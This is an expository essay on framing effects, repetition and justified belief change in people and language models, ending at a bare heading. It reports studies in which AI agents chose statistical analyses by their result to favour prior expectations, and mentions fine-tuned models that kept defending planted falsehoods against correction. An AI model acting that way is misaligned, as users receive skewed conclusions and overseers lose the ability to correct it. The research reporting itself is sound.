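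Giving language models more information does not reliably remove the framing effect. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) let models open up to four of seven information cards before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. The gap in choices between wordings fell to within 10 percentage points in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and card limit. Ten combinations still showed an effect, and six were inconclusive. The models mostly opened cards about the worst case and the reliability of the figures. Those cards would not explain why a writer had chosen a particular wording, so the wording may still have leaked information.

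McKenzie and colleagues also defend such choices on the grounds that a person's values may not settle which option is best. Someone who values a hat at "between $10 and $20" has no fixed answer to an offer of $15, and may accept it under one description and refuse it under another without making a mistake.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and argues that framing effects can be part of good reasoning. Sartre described a student torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying with his mother. Leaving is better if the student sees the choice as a matter of duty to society, and staying is better if he sees it as a matter of duty to his mother. Bermúdez thinks a rational person should be able to look at such a choice from each side and think critically about how the perspectives differ. While the conflict is unresolved, a frame that emphasizes one set of reasons may change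 the person's preference without making them irrational. Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, object that this confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of outcomes. On their account, the student could rank leaving higher in one respect and staying higher in another, as in any ordinary trade-off, without ranking the same outcome in two ways.

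These arguments about values do less to justify a changed credence, because whether the drug works does not depend on the model's goals. A loss wording might lead the model to consider a reason for doubt it would otherwise have overlooked, but once it has considered the same reasons under both wordings, they should support the same credence.

### A frame as a prior

Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, give framing a simple mathematical form. A sender chooses a frame *c*, which gives the reader a prior that depends on the frame. The reader then receives a signal *s* and updates by Bayes' rule:

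P(H | *s*, frame *c*) = prior under *c* × P(*s* | H) / P(*s* under *c*).

If a plain introduction leaves the model's prior for the drug at 0.30 and an enthusiastic one raises it to 0.40, the trial raises the probability to 0.63 or 0.73, respectively. The model updates correctly on the trial in both cases, but this can't correct the introduction's effect on the prior. However strong the trial is, the odds stay 1.56 times as high after the enthusiastic introduction as after the plain one. Pohl and colleagues found a similar pattern in people, whose initial opinions depended on wording while their responses to new arguments mostly did not.

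In this model the sender picks the frame before learning the facts. Dütting and colleagues give the example of a clothing brand that writes one slogan for a whole line and then sets discounts product by product. The slogan is the same whether a given jacket is good or bad, so its likelihood ratio would be 1 for a reader who knew how the brand worked. Dütting and colleagues leave open whether the reader's response to the frame is Bayesian. They mention that readers may interpret it by the conventions of society at large. In that case, a reader could be following generally reliable habits that the sender exploits.

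### The same data under different labels

The largest relevant experiment on AI agents varied what the data were said to describe. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents synthetic data to analyse with code. In the medical task, the agents used 20,000 health records to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The exposure was labelled COVID-19 vaccination, "exposure X" or alcohol use, and the numbers were identical under all three labels. In other tasks, Yang attributed the same election data to the United States, country X or Venezuela, and the same war-forecasting data to China and Taiwan, two unnamed states, or Turkey and Cyprus. Each agent analysed ten versions of each dataset five times under each label, for a total of 1,800 runs.

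Yang had first measured each agent's expectations by asking it to compare pairs of claims, and the agents' conclusions tended to match those expectations. When the medical data contained a real harmful effect, Claude Opus 4.8 was 84 percentage points more likely to find harm from alcohol than from vaccination. The gap was 70 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 88 for GLM-5.2. GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions hardly depended on the label.

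A Bayesian can defend much of this. "Alcohol causes throat cancer" and "vaccination causes throat cancer" are different propositions, so invariance does not require equal credences. Suppose the records are 20 times as probable if the exposure is harmful as if it is harmless. A prior of 0.90 for alcohol rises to 0.99, while a prior of 0.02 for vaccination rises only to 0.29. "Yes" for alcohol and "no" for vaccination are therefore both correct conclusions from the same data. Both also match what is known about the real world, and the agent was asked for its "best causal interpretation", not only for what the records showed.

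The agents' methods are harder to defend. A sound analysis adjusted only for patients' characteristics recorded before the exposure. If an analysis also adjusted for clinic visits and medication recorded afterwards, the harmful effect looked smaller. Yang built a second dataset in which the exposure had no effect but the same adjustment made it look harmful. The table gives each pair of results as alcohol / vaccination.

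| Agent | Commands run after the first sound analysis: harmful data | Same: no-effect data | Preferred analysis used the later variables: harmful data | Same: no-effect data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.1 / 4.5 | 1.7 / 1.5 | 6% / 66% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16.0 / 19.2 | 17.6 / 14.2 | 0% / 8% | 12% / 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.9 / 4.2 | 3.7 / 3.2 | 40% / 72% | 20% / 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 / 5.2 | 4.8 / 5.1 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

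Three agents worked longer when the sound analysis contradicted their expectations. Yang counts this as a sign of motivated reasoning, the selective use of evidence to favour a conclusion. But the extra work may be reasonable on its own, because a surprising result is more likely to be a mistake and so deserves more checking.

Choosing an analysis by its result is different, because an agent that adjusts its analysis to favour its prior and then weighs the result against that prior counts the prior twice. The agents might have assumed that clinic visits play a different causal role for vaccines than for alcohol, but that would not explain why GLM-5.2 favoured the later variables more for vaccination in one dataset and more for alcohol in the other. Gemini showed the same reversal, though each percentage comes from 50 runs, so its 8% and 12% represent only four and six runs.

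Gemini's results also show why the conclusion and the method need separate tests. Its 70-point gap means it answered "no" in at least 70% of the vaccination runs, yet it preferred an analysis with the later variables in only 8%. So in most of those runs, its prior probably affected how it interpreted the estimate more than which variables it adjusted for.

Yang also gave GLM-5.2 clearer instructions. Specifying that the target was the total causal effect reduced the gap from 88 points to 72, and adding that the visits and medication came after the exposure reduced it to 54. Neither clarification provides information about whether vaccines cause cancer, so the 34 points that disappeared are hard to attribute to a legitimate prior.

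### Letting a coin choose the words

Anyone can defend a shift by claiming that the wording carried information, an excuse as flexible as the invented proposition S in the superconditioning objection. McKenzie and colleagues accept a stricter standard, under which the conditions that lead speakers to choose a wording must also justify the listener's response to it. Honda and colleagues' counts meet the first part of that standard for the glass. Nobody has made comparable counts for most of the wordings that shift language models' answers.

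A more direct test takes the choice of wording away from the writer. Before the model reads the report, the experimenter tells it that a coin flip decided which of the two wordings it would see. Each wording is then equally probable whether or not the drug works, so its likelihood ratio is 1. In the earlier example, the credences of 0.67 and 0.58 should both return to 0.63. If the model understands and believes this explanation, any remaining gap is drift.

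The model might close the gap only because it treats the mention of a coin as a hint to ignore the wording. A graded version, in which the coin decides half the cases and the writer decides the other half, can check for this. The likelihood ratios then become 1.1 and 0.9, and the gap should shrink from about 9 points to about 5. Zhang and colleagues' test was different because it told models to ignore positive or negative phrasing without making the wording uninformative.

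*From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six preregistered experiments, with 1,211 people, that came close to the coin-flip test. The experiments described the same odds in two ways, such as "90% chance of winning" and "10% chance of losing". Limiting the speaker's freedom to choose the wording only occasionally weakened the framing effect, mainly when the same person saw both versions. Making the speaker a competitor weakened it consistently. People apparently discount wording from someone with opposing interests, as the information view predicts, but often fail to discount it when the speaker had little choice. Either they don't consider what the lack of choice implies, or part of the effect never depended on leaked information.

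No published study seems to have run the test on a language model with gain and loss wordings. The closest result again concerns anchors. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) compared numbers presented as random with numbers from an informative source and found that models responded differently. On the same kind of index as before, Qwen3 scored about 0.95 for irrelevant anchors and gpt-oss scored about 0.04. Because an irrelevant number is not evidence, leakage cannot justify Qwen3's response.

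A version of the test would also work for Yang's agents. An experimenter could tell an agent that a coin flip had decided whether to label the exposure column "vaccination" or "alcohol". The agent's knowledge of vaccines would then have no bearing on the records, so a Bayesian agent would reach the same conclusion under both labels. Any remaining gap could no longer be attributed to a reasonable prior.

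## The reasoning view: argument can change a belief without new evidence

On the reasoning view, sound reasoning can justify a change of credence even when the reasoner learns no new fact about the world. If a coin flip chose the wording of a question, the wording gives a model no new information that could justify a different credence, but a restatement can still help a reader notice something that already followed from what they knew. An argument or a proof can do the same.

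Argument can change a belief without new evidence in any reasoner that has not worked out all the consequences of what it knows, which includes every person and every language model. For example, reasoning helped newer models with Filbry and colleagues' invented proteins, even though the prompts already contained every number needed.

### Is 2,021 prime?

Suppose a reasoner knows the rules of arithmetic and that 14 of the 100 numbers from 2,001 to 2,100 are prime. Before it does any work on 2,021, a credence of 0.14 that this number is prime seems sensible. It then tries some small divisors, and each time one fails to divide 2,021, it can ignore the multiples of that divisor in the range.

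| What the reasoner has found | Numbers left in the range | Credence that 2,021 is prime |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 14/100 = 0.14 |
| 2 does not divide it | 50 | 14/50 = 0.28 |
| Nor does 3 | 33 | 14/33 = 0.42 |
| Nor does 5 | 26 | 14/26 = 0.54 |

A friend now points out that 2,021 is 2,025 − 4, or 45² − 2². A difference of two squares always factorises, so 2,021 = (45 − 2)(45 + 2) = 43 × 47, and the credence that 2,021 is prime drops to 0.

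All these changes seem right, and none of them came from an observation. The last came from a restatement, since "2,025 − 4" is another name for the same number. A reasoner who has seen the factors will assign probability 0 under either name, so this is not the kind of framing effect that is wrong on the invariance view. A helpful restatement can justify a change over time, but not a lasting difference between two wordings that the reasoner understands equally well.

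### Logical omniscience

Standard Bayesian theory cannot describe what happened here. The laws of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, so a reasoner who obeys them is certain of every logical truth, however long its proof (a property called logical omniscience). The rules of arithmetic imply that 2,021 is not prime, so anyone certain of those rules should have given "2,021 is prime" a probability of 0 from the start and learned nothing from the friend's remark.

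Conditionalization does not help. If T is a theorem, its probability is already 1, so for any hypothesis H

P(H | T) = P(H and T) / P(T) = P(H) / 1 = P(H).

The same problem arises in the drug example. Suppose a model has the prior of 0.30 and both likelihoods but estimates a posterior of 0.50. When someone shows it the multiplication, it changes its estimate to 0.63. Under standard theory, the 0.50 is incoherent, but the theory has no rule for revising it to 0.63 because it describes reasoners who never make arithmetic mistakes.

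### Probabilities that change through thought

The statistician I. J. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thinking alone, and applied it to computer chess. A chess program has the rules and the position on the board from the start, and together these settle whether White can force a win. The program's estimate of White's chances should still change as it searches further ahead. Good's term names this kind of change but does not provide a way to tell which changes are justified.

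In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking questioned the argument that seems to require logical omniscience. In that argument, a reasoner who assigns probability 0.54 to 2,021 being prime will pay $54 for a ticket worth $100 if it is prime, and is certain to lose the money. But the loss is certain only if we leave out every possibility in which 2,021 is prime, and the reasoner has not yet ruled those out. Hacking proposed judging a reasoner by its personal possibilities, those its observations and reasoning have not yet eliminated. By that standard, $54 is a fair price until the reasoner learns the factors. Calculation then eliminates possibilities just as observation does, and the laws of probability apply to those that remain.

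A reasoner who never calculates never rules anything out, so this may seem to excuse laziness. Hacking answers with Good's theorem that free information never lowers a reasoner's expected score. Suppose a bet wins one point if 2,021 is prime and loses one if it isn't. A reasoner who gives a probability of 0.54 that it is prime and bets straight away expects 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08 points. A reasoner who settles the question first will bet only if the number is prime, which raises the expected score to 0.54. The calculation is therefore worth 0.46 points, and skipping it is irrational if that gain outweighs the effort. Staying at 0.54 is hard to justify for a model that can factorise 2,021 in a line of text.

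Hacking's proposal covers what a reasoner should do after eliminating a possibility, but not whether the reasoner was right to eliminate it. A fallacy can also lead someone to dismiss a possibility.

### Radical probabilism

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected another standard assumption, that learning means becoming certain of something. Someone who sees a piece of cloth by candlelight may raise their credence that it is green from 0.3 to 0.7 without becoming certain of any statement. Jeffrey called his position radical probabilism. Abram Demski's *Radical Probabilism* explains that it keeps the laws of probability for credences held at any one time but drops the assumptions that make conditionalization the only legitimate way to change them. Thinking can then change a credence directly. However, a reasoner who strictly obeys the laws at each moment is still certain of every theorem,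 so radical probabilism needs something like Hacking's personal possibilities to cover the case of 2,021.

Belief change without conditionalization is still constrained. Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, applied the requirement of coherence over time to a reasoner's credences about its own credences. He derived the martingale condition without assuming a particular model of how beliefs change, so the condition applies to thinking as well as observing. The search for divisors satisfies it. Before testing 2, the reasoner's credence is 0.14, and it has a 50% chance of moving to 0.28 and a 50% chance of moving to 0, which average to 0.14.

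*Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo, 2026) extends Jeffrey's approach in a way that bears on restatements. When a reasoner conditionalizes on E, every probability conditional on E stays the same. Yablo argues that learning E can also change our views about *how* E is true, and that those probabilities should then change too. For example, "the patient recovered" is true in the same circumstances as "the patient recovered because of the drug or for some other reason", but only the second mentions two ways of recovering. On Yablo's account, two statements that are true in the same circumstances can support different updates if different things make them true. That contradicts extensionality, and it could justify some responses to wording even when the words were chosen by coin flip.

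### A market in theorems

The most developed theory of credences that improve with thought is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues set out in *Logical Induction* (2016). It treats a reasoner's credence in a mathematical sentence as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true. A credence of 0.54 means the reasoner will buy or sell the share at 54 cents. A separate deductive process adds to a list of proved statements day by day.

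Traders may bet against the reasoner using any efficient strategy, meaning one that a computer can carry out in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. Roughly, a trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit it. Unlike the classic Dutch book test, the criterion allows the reasoner small or temporary losses. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the central theorem, that for any deductive process, some computable sequence of credences satisfies the criterion.

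The criterion implies that each credence converges over time. If the price of a share kept swinging below 40 cents and above 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, which the criterion forbids. At any time the credences may break the laws of probability slightly, so the theory does not require logical omniscience.

These guarantees concern the long run. A reasoner can satisfy the criterion and still respond foolishly to a particular argument, as long as nobody can keep profiting from such mistakes. Satisfying the criterion therefore doesn't show that a single shift from 0.30 to 0.60 was justified.

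### Good arguments and slick ones

The friend could instead have remarked that 2,017, 2,027 and 2,029 are all prime, so 2,021, which lies among them, very probably is too. Those three numbers are prime, but that is a bad reason to think 2,021 is. If the reasoner moved from 0.54 to 0.80 in response, it would have changed its mind without new observations, just as it did on seeing the factors. Anyone who holds the reasoning view therefore needs a test that separates the two changes, because without one any drift could be defended as reasoning.

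One possible test is whether the change survives the best counterargument. If an argument raises a model's credence in the drug from 0.30 to 0.60 and a rebuttal brings it back to 0.32, little of the shift was robust. The factorisation passes this test because anyone can check it by multiplying 43 by 47. On contested questions, though, the result depends on the opponent's skill, and the rebuttal may be slicker than the original argument. A change can also survive because the model resists correction, as when Slocum and colleagues' fine-tuned models kept defending planted falsehoods.

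Another test is to present the same arguments in a different order. If a model ends at 0.60 after reading A then B, and at 0.45 after B then A, at least one of those credences is wrong. The test is easy to run, needs no answer key, and catches a model that adopts whatever the last argument recommends. But it misses the effect of a slick argument that multiplies the odds by 3.5 wherever it appears, since multiplication gives the same product in any order. It can also be too strict for a limited reasoner. For example, the hint about 45² − 2² helps someone who already knows how to factorise a difference of squares, but someone who learns the rule afterwards may not think to return to the hint.

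The remaining candidate is accuracy on questions with known answers. An experimenter can give a model arguments for true and false claims and count how often each kind convinces it, as with the count of florid reports on drugs that did and did not work. If a style of argument convinces the model of false claims as often as true ones, being convinced by it is no reason to change a belief. Another version of the test, based on logical induction, uses a simple trader that sells shares in a claim at the model's price each time the model has read a florid argument for it. If the trader makes steady profits once the answers are known, the model is giving florid arguments too much weight.

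Accuracy is the best of the three tests, because a stubborn model or a consistently gullible one can pass one of the others. But a model that weighs arguments well in one domain, such as arithmetic, may weigh them badly in another, such as ethics, where there are no agreed answers to check against. Where such answers are missing, the counterargument and reordering tests can expose bad belief changes but cannot confirm good ones.

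### A model answering the same question a hundred times

*From Drift to Coherence*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, describes an experiment in which a model's beliefs change without outside evidence. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B for a list of 100 answers to the same multiple-choice question, one letter per line. They told the model to give each option a probability and to draw every letter from those probabilities, independently of the letters above. At each line they recorded the model's exact probability for each option, and they averaged these over many separate lists.

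A model that followed the instructions would have the same probabilities on every line. But on a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the average probabilities shifted markedly over about the first five answers and then levelled off. Falck and colleagues, by contrast, saw the drift only in longer runs.

The researchers reduced the early movement in two ways. They fine-tuned the model so that its early predictions matched its later ones, or they started the list with "seed" answers, drawn by asking the question in the ordinary way. They also measured accuracy, treating each answer's share of a long list as the model's settled belief in that answer. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly without fine-tuning. ARC is a set of science questions, and TinyMMLU covers many academic subjects.

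| Model and test | List, no seeds | List, one seed | List, five seeds | Direct question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 50.0 | 74.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC | 62.6 | 77.8 | 80.7 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TinyMMLU | 46.0 | 59.2 | 61.2 | 61.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B, CommonsenseQA | 57.4 | 60.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B, ARC | 63.8 | 67.3 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B, TinyMMLU | 44.0 | 49.0 | 54.0 | 52.2 |

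If the early movement were calculation, the settled belief should be at least as accurate as a direct answer. Without seeds, it was less accurate in all six rows, by 28 points for Llama on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy with seeds does not show that the model was working anything out either, because the seeds came from the direct question, and a model could match the direct answer's accuracy by copying them.

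The long and unusual instructions may have lowered accuracy from the first line, in which case the movement did not cause the loss. Comparing the first answer with later ones in the same list would test this, but the published accuracies are for different prompts. Still, the movement looks more like drift, or adjustment to an odd format, than calculation, because the model wrote only letters, with no room to work through the problem, and the prompt had told it to ignore the only new text it saw.

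The results also show that coherence can improve while calibration worsens. For Llama on CommonsenseQA, five seeds reduced the drift, but the typical gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.20. The researchers warn that a steadier belief is not necessarily better calibrated.

In a smaller experiment, a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model wrote out a full solution before each answer to maths and science problems, so this model could calculate before answering. Its solutions also shifted at first and then became more alike. The experiment measured how similar the model's internal representations were, which doesn't show whether the later solutions were more often correct. Checking how often the solutions were correct at each position in the list would show this.

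### Five verdicts on the drug report

A model that has read the plain trial report once is at 0.63. The table shows what each view allows when the report appears in one of the four altered forms.

| View | Pasted in twice | Retold as a story | "20 of 100 did not recover" | Expert's name added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Stay at 0.63, since an exact copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 | Move less from 0.30 if the trial may be invented | Move only if the wording is diagnostic | Move as far as the expert's reliability warrants |
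| Coherence | Do not rise because of a copy the model knew was coming | Stories must not push credence in a predictable direction | Credences after the two wordings must average 0.63 | If finding the name raises credence, finding no name must lower it |
| Invariance | Stay at 0.63 | Stay at 0.63 if the story vouches for the same facts | Stay at 0.63 | No verdict, since the name adds content |
| Information | Move only if the decision to repeat reveals something | Move if the choice of genre reveals how far the writer vouches for the figures | May fall if writers use this wording for disappointing results | May move if the choice to mention the expert reveals something |
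| Reasoning | May move if rereading exposes a missed implication | May move if the dialogue contains a sound argument | May move if the wording exposes a missed implication, but then both wordings should get the same credence | The name alone is no argument |

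## When repetition counts as further evidence

An exact copy of the trial report should normally leave a model's credence in the drug at 0.63, while a second, independent trial with the same result should raise it to 0.87. Much repetition falls between these cases. Journalists rewrite press releases and websites copy one another, so a reader who sees a claim twice often can't tell whether a second person checked it.

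### What a second report is worth

Suppose the second report has an even chance of being a copy of the first. A copy is bound to be favourable, because the first report was. If the second report describes a new trial instead, it will be favourable 80% of the time when the drug works and 20% of the time when it does not. The probability of a second favourable report is therefore

if the drug works: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

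if it does not: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which moves the odds from 12:7 to 18:7 and the credence to 0.72. Even a 10% chance of copying lowers the likelihood ratio from 4 to about 2.9, because a copy of a good report will also be good even if the drug is useless.

With more reports, the credence also depends on whether they were copied independently or together. If nine more favourable reports arrive and each has its own even chance of being a copy of the first, each multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the credence ends above 0.98. But if a single coin toss decides whether all nine are copies or all nine are new trials, their combined likelihood ratio is only 1.13, and the credence ends at 0.66, lower than after just one such report. Nine new trials would all be favourable only 13% of the time even if the drug worked, so the unanimity is mostly a sign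 of copying.

A copy can also carry some information of its own. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which estimates the probability of consciousness from many overlapping indicators, illustrates double counting with the example of someone who buys two copies of the same newspaper and gains no evidence from the second. Two different newspapers that rely on the same wire report provide a little more evidence than one, presumably because a second editor had the chance to reject the story. Similarly, if a journal reprints only trials whose data it has rechecked, a reprint adds evidence even though every word is the same.

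### How repetition affects people

People tend to find a statement more believable when they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, had people rate 60 plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. The statements included a true one, that lithium is the lightest metal, and a false one, that the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947. Ratings rose for the statements repeated in every session, whether true or false, and did not change for the others.

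*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with about 31,000 participants. After correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, repetition raised truth ratings by an average of 0.37 standard deviations. General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference. The effect was 0.10 when people had judged each statement's truth on first reading it and 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task. Cues that a particular statement was false reversed the effect on average. People can evidently discount repetition, more easily if they assess the claim when they first encounter it or learn something specific against it.

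Each further repetition raises a statement's perceived truth by less. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and asked a week later how truthful each seemed on a six-point scale. The average was 3.64 for new statements, 4.26 for those shown once, 4.78 for those shown nine times and 4.87 for those shown 27 times. A reader who suspected that the repetitions shared a source would show a similar pattern, because they would give later ones less weight. But the experimenters decided how often each statement appeared, so the number of showings was no evidence of its truth and none of the rise was warranted.

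Repetition can also make people believe a claim less. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system. The claim that microcredit reduces poverty appeared up to seven times in the interview. The repetition made the claim seem truer, but it also made readers suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, which lowered their belief. That suspicion can be justified on the information view, because a speaker's decision to repeat something may reveal an aim.

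Repetition seems to make even claims that people know to be absurd, such as that the Earth is a perfect square, more believable, which psychologists long thought impossible. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reanalysed a 2019 experiment with 80 statements, from highly implausible to highly plausible. Repetition had raised the share of "true" answers by 4 percentage points on average, with the largest gains for statements that about half the participants believed. The model that best fitted the data assumes that repetition raises the underlying plausibility of every statement by the same amount. This increase hardly changes the answers when almost no one or almost everyone already believes the statement.

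Aktepe and Heck emphasise that the choice of scale matters here. By their estimate, repetition would raise the share of people who call a statement true to about 55% if it started at 50%, and to 2.8% if it started at 2%. The second change is smaller in percentage points, but it multiplies the odds by 1.39, compared with 1.24 for the first. If these shares were one person's credences, a Bayesian would have to conclude that the person treated repetition as stronger evidence for an absurd claim than for an uncertain one.

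### Is familiarity a fair cue?

The usual explanation of the effect is processing fluency, the ease with which someone takes in a statement. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people treat the ease as a sign of truth. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, defend this habit with Bayes' rule:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / P(fluent).

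If exposure makes true and false statements equally fluent, then among statements a person has met before, P(fluent | true) equals P(fluent). These terms cancel in Bayes' theorem, so P(true | fluent) = P(true). If 90% of the statements someone has met are true, a fluent one has a 90% chance of being true.

This is a reason to trust familiar statements in general, but it does not show that repetition should raise anyone's credence. If true and false statements are equally fluent, fluency has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the 90% comes entirely from the person's mostly honest surroundings. Familiarity is evidence only if a true statement tends to recur more often than a false one.

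Reber and Unkelbach give a reason to think that a true statement is repeated more often than any particular false one. The Great Pyramid has one true height and countless false ones, so people who know the height repeat the same number, while people who are wrong can give many different numbers. The argument fails when the errors aren't independent, because people misled by the same rumour or advertising campaign all repeat the same wrong number.

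Even if true statements recur more often, familiarity may not make a claim probable. In an example that Reber and Unkelbach credit to a reviewer, one in 1,000 possible statements is true, and a true statement has a one-in-three chance of being fluent, compared with one in 1,000 for a false one. Fluency then has a likelihood ratio of 333, but a fluent statement is only about 25% likely to be true.

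People also seem to learn from experience what fluency means. In a 2007 experiment by Unkelbach, participants practised on statements where the easily legible ones were false, and afterwards they judged repeated statements *less* likely to be true. *Truth feels easy* tested whether ordinary experience could teach people that easier reading signals truth. Participants found statements they knew to be true easier to read than those they knew to be false, but the difference disappeared when they did not know which statements were true. Fluency may therefore reflect what a reader already believes more than what is true.

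The defence applies even less to a report pasted twice into a prompt. Someone who finds a claim vaguely familiar may not remember where they came across it, but a language model has both copies in its input and can compare them word for word.

### An extra source or an extra copy

Repetition usually adds both another source and another copy of the text. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) separated the two in tests of 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used invented people, buildings, products and other entities, so no model could already know the answers. Each prompt contained two tables about the same entity that gave different but equally plausible values for one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose one value.

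The experimenters then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how the probabilities changed:

source preference = P(answer A | tables with sources) − P(answer A | tables without sources).

The tables appeared in both orders, so that a habit of favouring one position would not look like a preference for a source. Every model preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available". Overall, government agencies came first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

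Schuster and colleagues use this ranking as a baseline but do not claim it is correct. However much a model trusts a government agency over a social media user, the user's table should not gain weight by appearing twice. They tested this by setting one government table against social media users in three ways. The last column of the results table gives the average change in preference, in percentage points, compared with one table and one source on each side.

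| Support for the social media answer | Users | Copies of the table | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| Two users named above a single table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 |
| One user, with the same table twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 |

A second user made little difference when the table appeared only once, and the models still preferred the government answer. Simply repeating the table shifted them by 30 points, enough to make them prefer the social media answer. Attributing the copy to a different person added only about 4 points more. For a model that starts at 0.50, a 30-point shift corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as an entire independent trial in the drug example.

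The 6.2-point change is not necessarily too small, because two users with identical tables may have copied from each other, and the experiment does not specify how likely that is. Someone could also argue that two tables suggest separate posts while one table with two names suggests a joint post, which would justify some difference between the first two rows. Neither argument applies when the same user's table appears twice.

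Repetition also helped tables with no source, which mostly beat a sourced table once they appeared twice. The experimenters then told the models to assess the sources' credibility and not to let simple repetition influence them. This weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

These results may not generalise far, for two reasons. The models had to answer immediately, and a model that first writes out who supplied each table might notice the duplicate. They also had to choose one of the two values, so they couldn't give the most sensible reply, that the tables don't settle the matter. However, when the experimenters added the option "Can't be answered" to the basic comparison of sources, most models still chose one of the two values in most cases.

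### Training a model to discount copies

Schuster and colleagues also trained a model to give copies less weight, using a method called distillation, in which a "student" model learns to match the outputs of a "teacher". Here both began as the same 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. The teacher stayed fixed, and the student learned from pairs of prompts that were identical except that one of them contained a duplicated table. Training minimised

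loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without copy ‖ student without copy) + 0.8 × D(teacher without copy ‖ student with copy).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as the student gives less probability to answers the teacher favours. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the original model's. The second makes its answer to the duplicated prompt match the teacher's answer to the prompt without the duplicate. In Bayesian terms, this trains the student to give an exact copy a likelihood ratio of 1. Suppose the teacher gives the government answer a probability of 0.60 and the student gives it 0.30 after seeing the other table twice. D is then about 0.19, and it falls to 0 if the student returns to 0.60.

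The training prompts attributed tables to newspapers and private individuals, while the test used government agencies and social media users. When a government table competed with one that had no source, the training and a prompt to consider credibility together cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table. When the competing table came from a social media user, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

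This is a large improvement, but the experimenters note that a program that deleted duplicate tables would also work on a test this simple. A harder test would include second reports that *should* count. The trained model's responses to two users with one table and two users with two tables became more alike, which is good if the layout is irrelevant. But a model that ignored all agreement could achieve the same result, and it would also ignore a second, independent drug trial. An experimenter could check for this by stating in the prompt whether the second source had done its own research.

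### Does repetition raise truth ratings in particular?

A model might rate a repeated claim as truer because it rates everything familiar more highly, a tendency that psychologists call the mere exposure effect in people. In 2023, Griffin and colleagues tested this possibility on text-davinci-003, a now-obsolete OpenAI model. The model rated repeated statements higher for truth, but not for interest, importance or sentiment.

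*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) found that this result does not hold for language models in general. The researchers told four models to act as social media users and showed them five feeds of four posts each. One post appeared in every feed, and the other 15 appeared once. In the same conversation, the models then rated the repeated post's claim and three new claims from 1 to 7. The table shows the average rating for repeated claims minus the average for new ones.

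| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues infer an illusory truth effect in Gemma, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings, and a mere exposure effect in Qwen, because its importance ratings rose more than its truth ratings. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change significantly. The distinction between the two effects may help explain what causes the shift, but it does not make Qwen's beliefs more reliable. Qwen's truth ratings rose slightly more than Gemma's, so a user who relied on them would be misled just as much.

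The experiment also can't show how much of the rise is drift, because it compares claims that appeared five times with claims that had not appeared at all. The first post might reasonably count as some evidence, since somebody apparently thought the claim worth posting, but the other four only repeat it. A third group of claims that had appeared once would separate the effect of the first post from the effect of repetition, as the baseline with one table on each side did for Schuster and colleagues. The rest of the feed also mattered, with differences between feeds accounting for about 25% of the variation in ratings, roughly as much as differences between the statements.

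### Copies in different words

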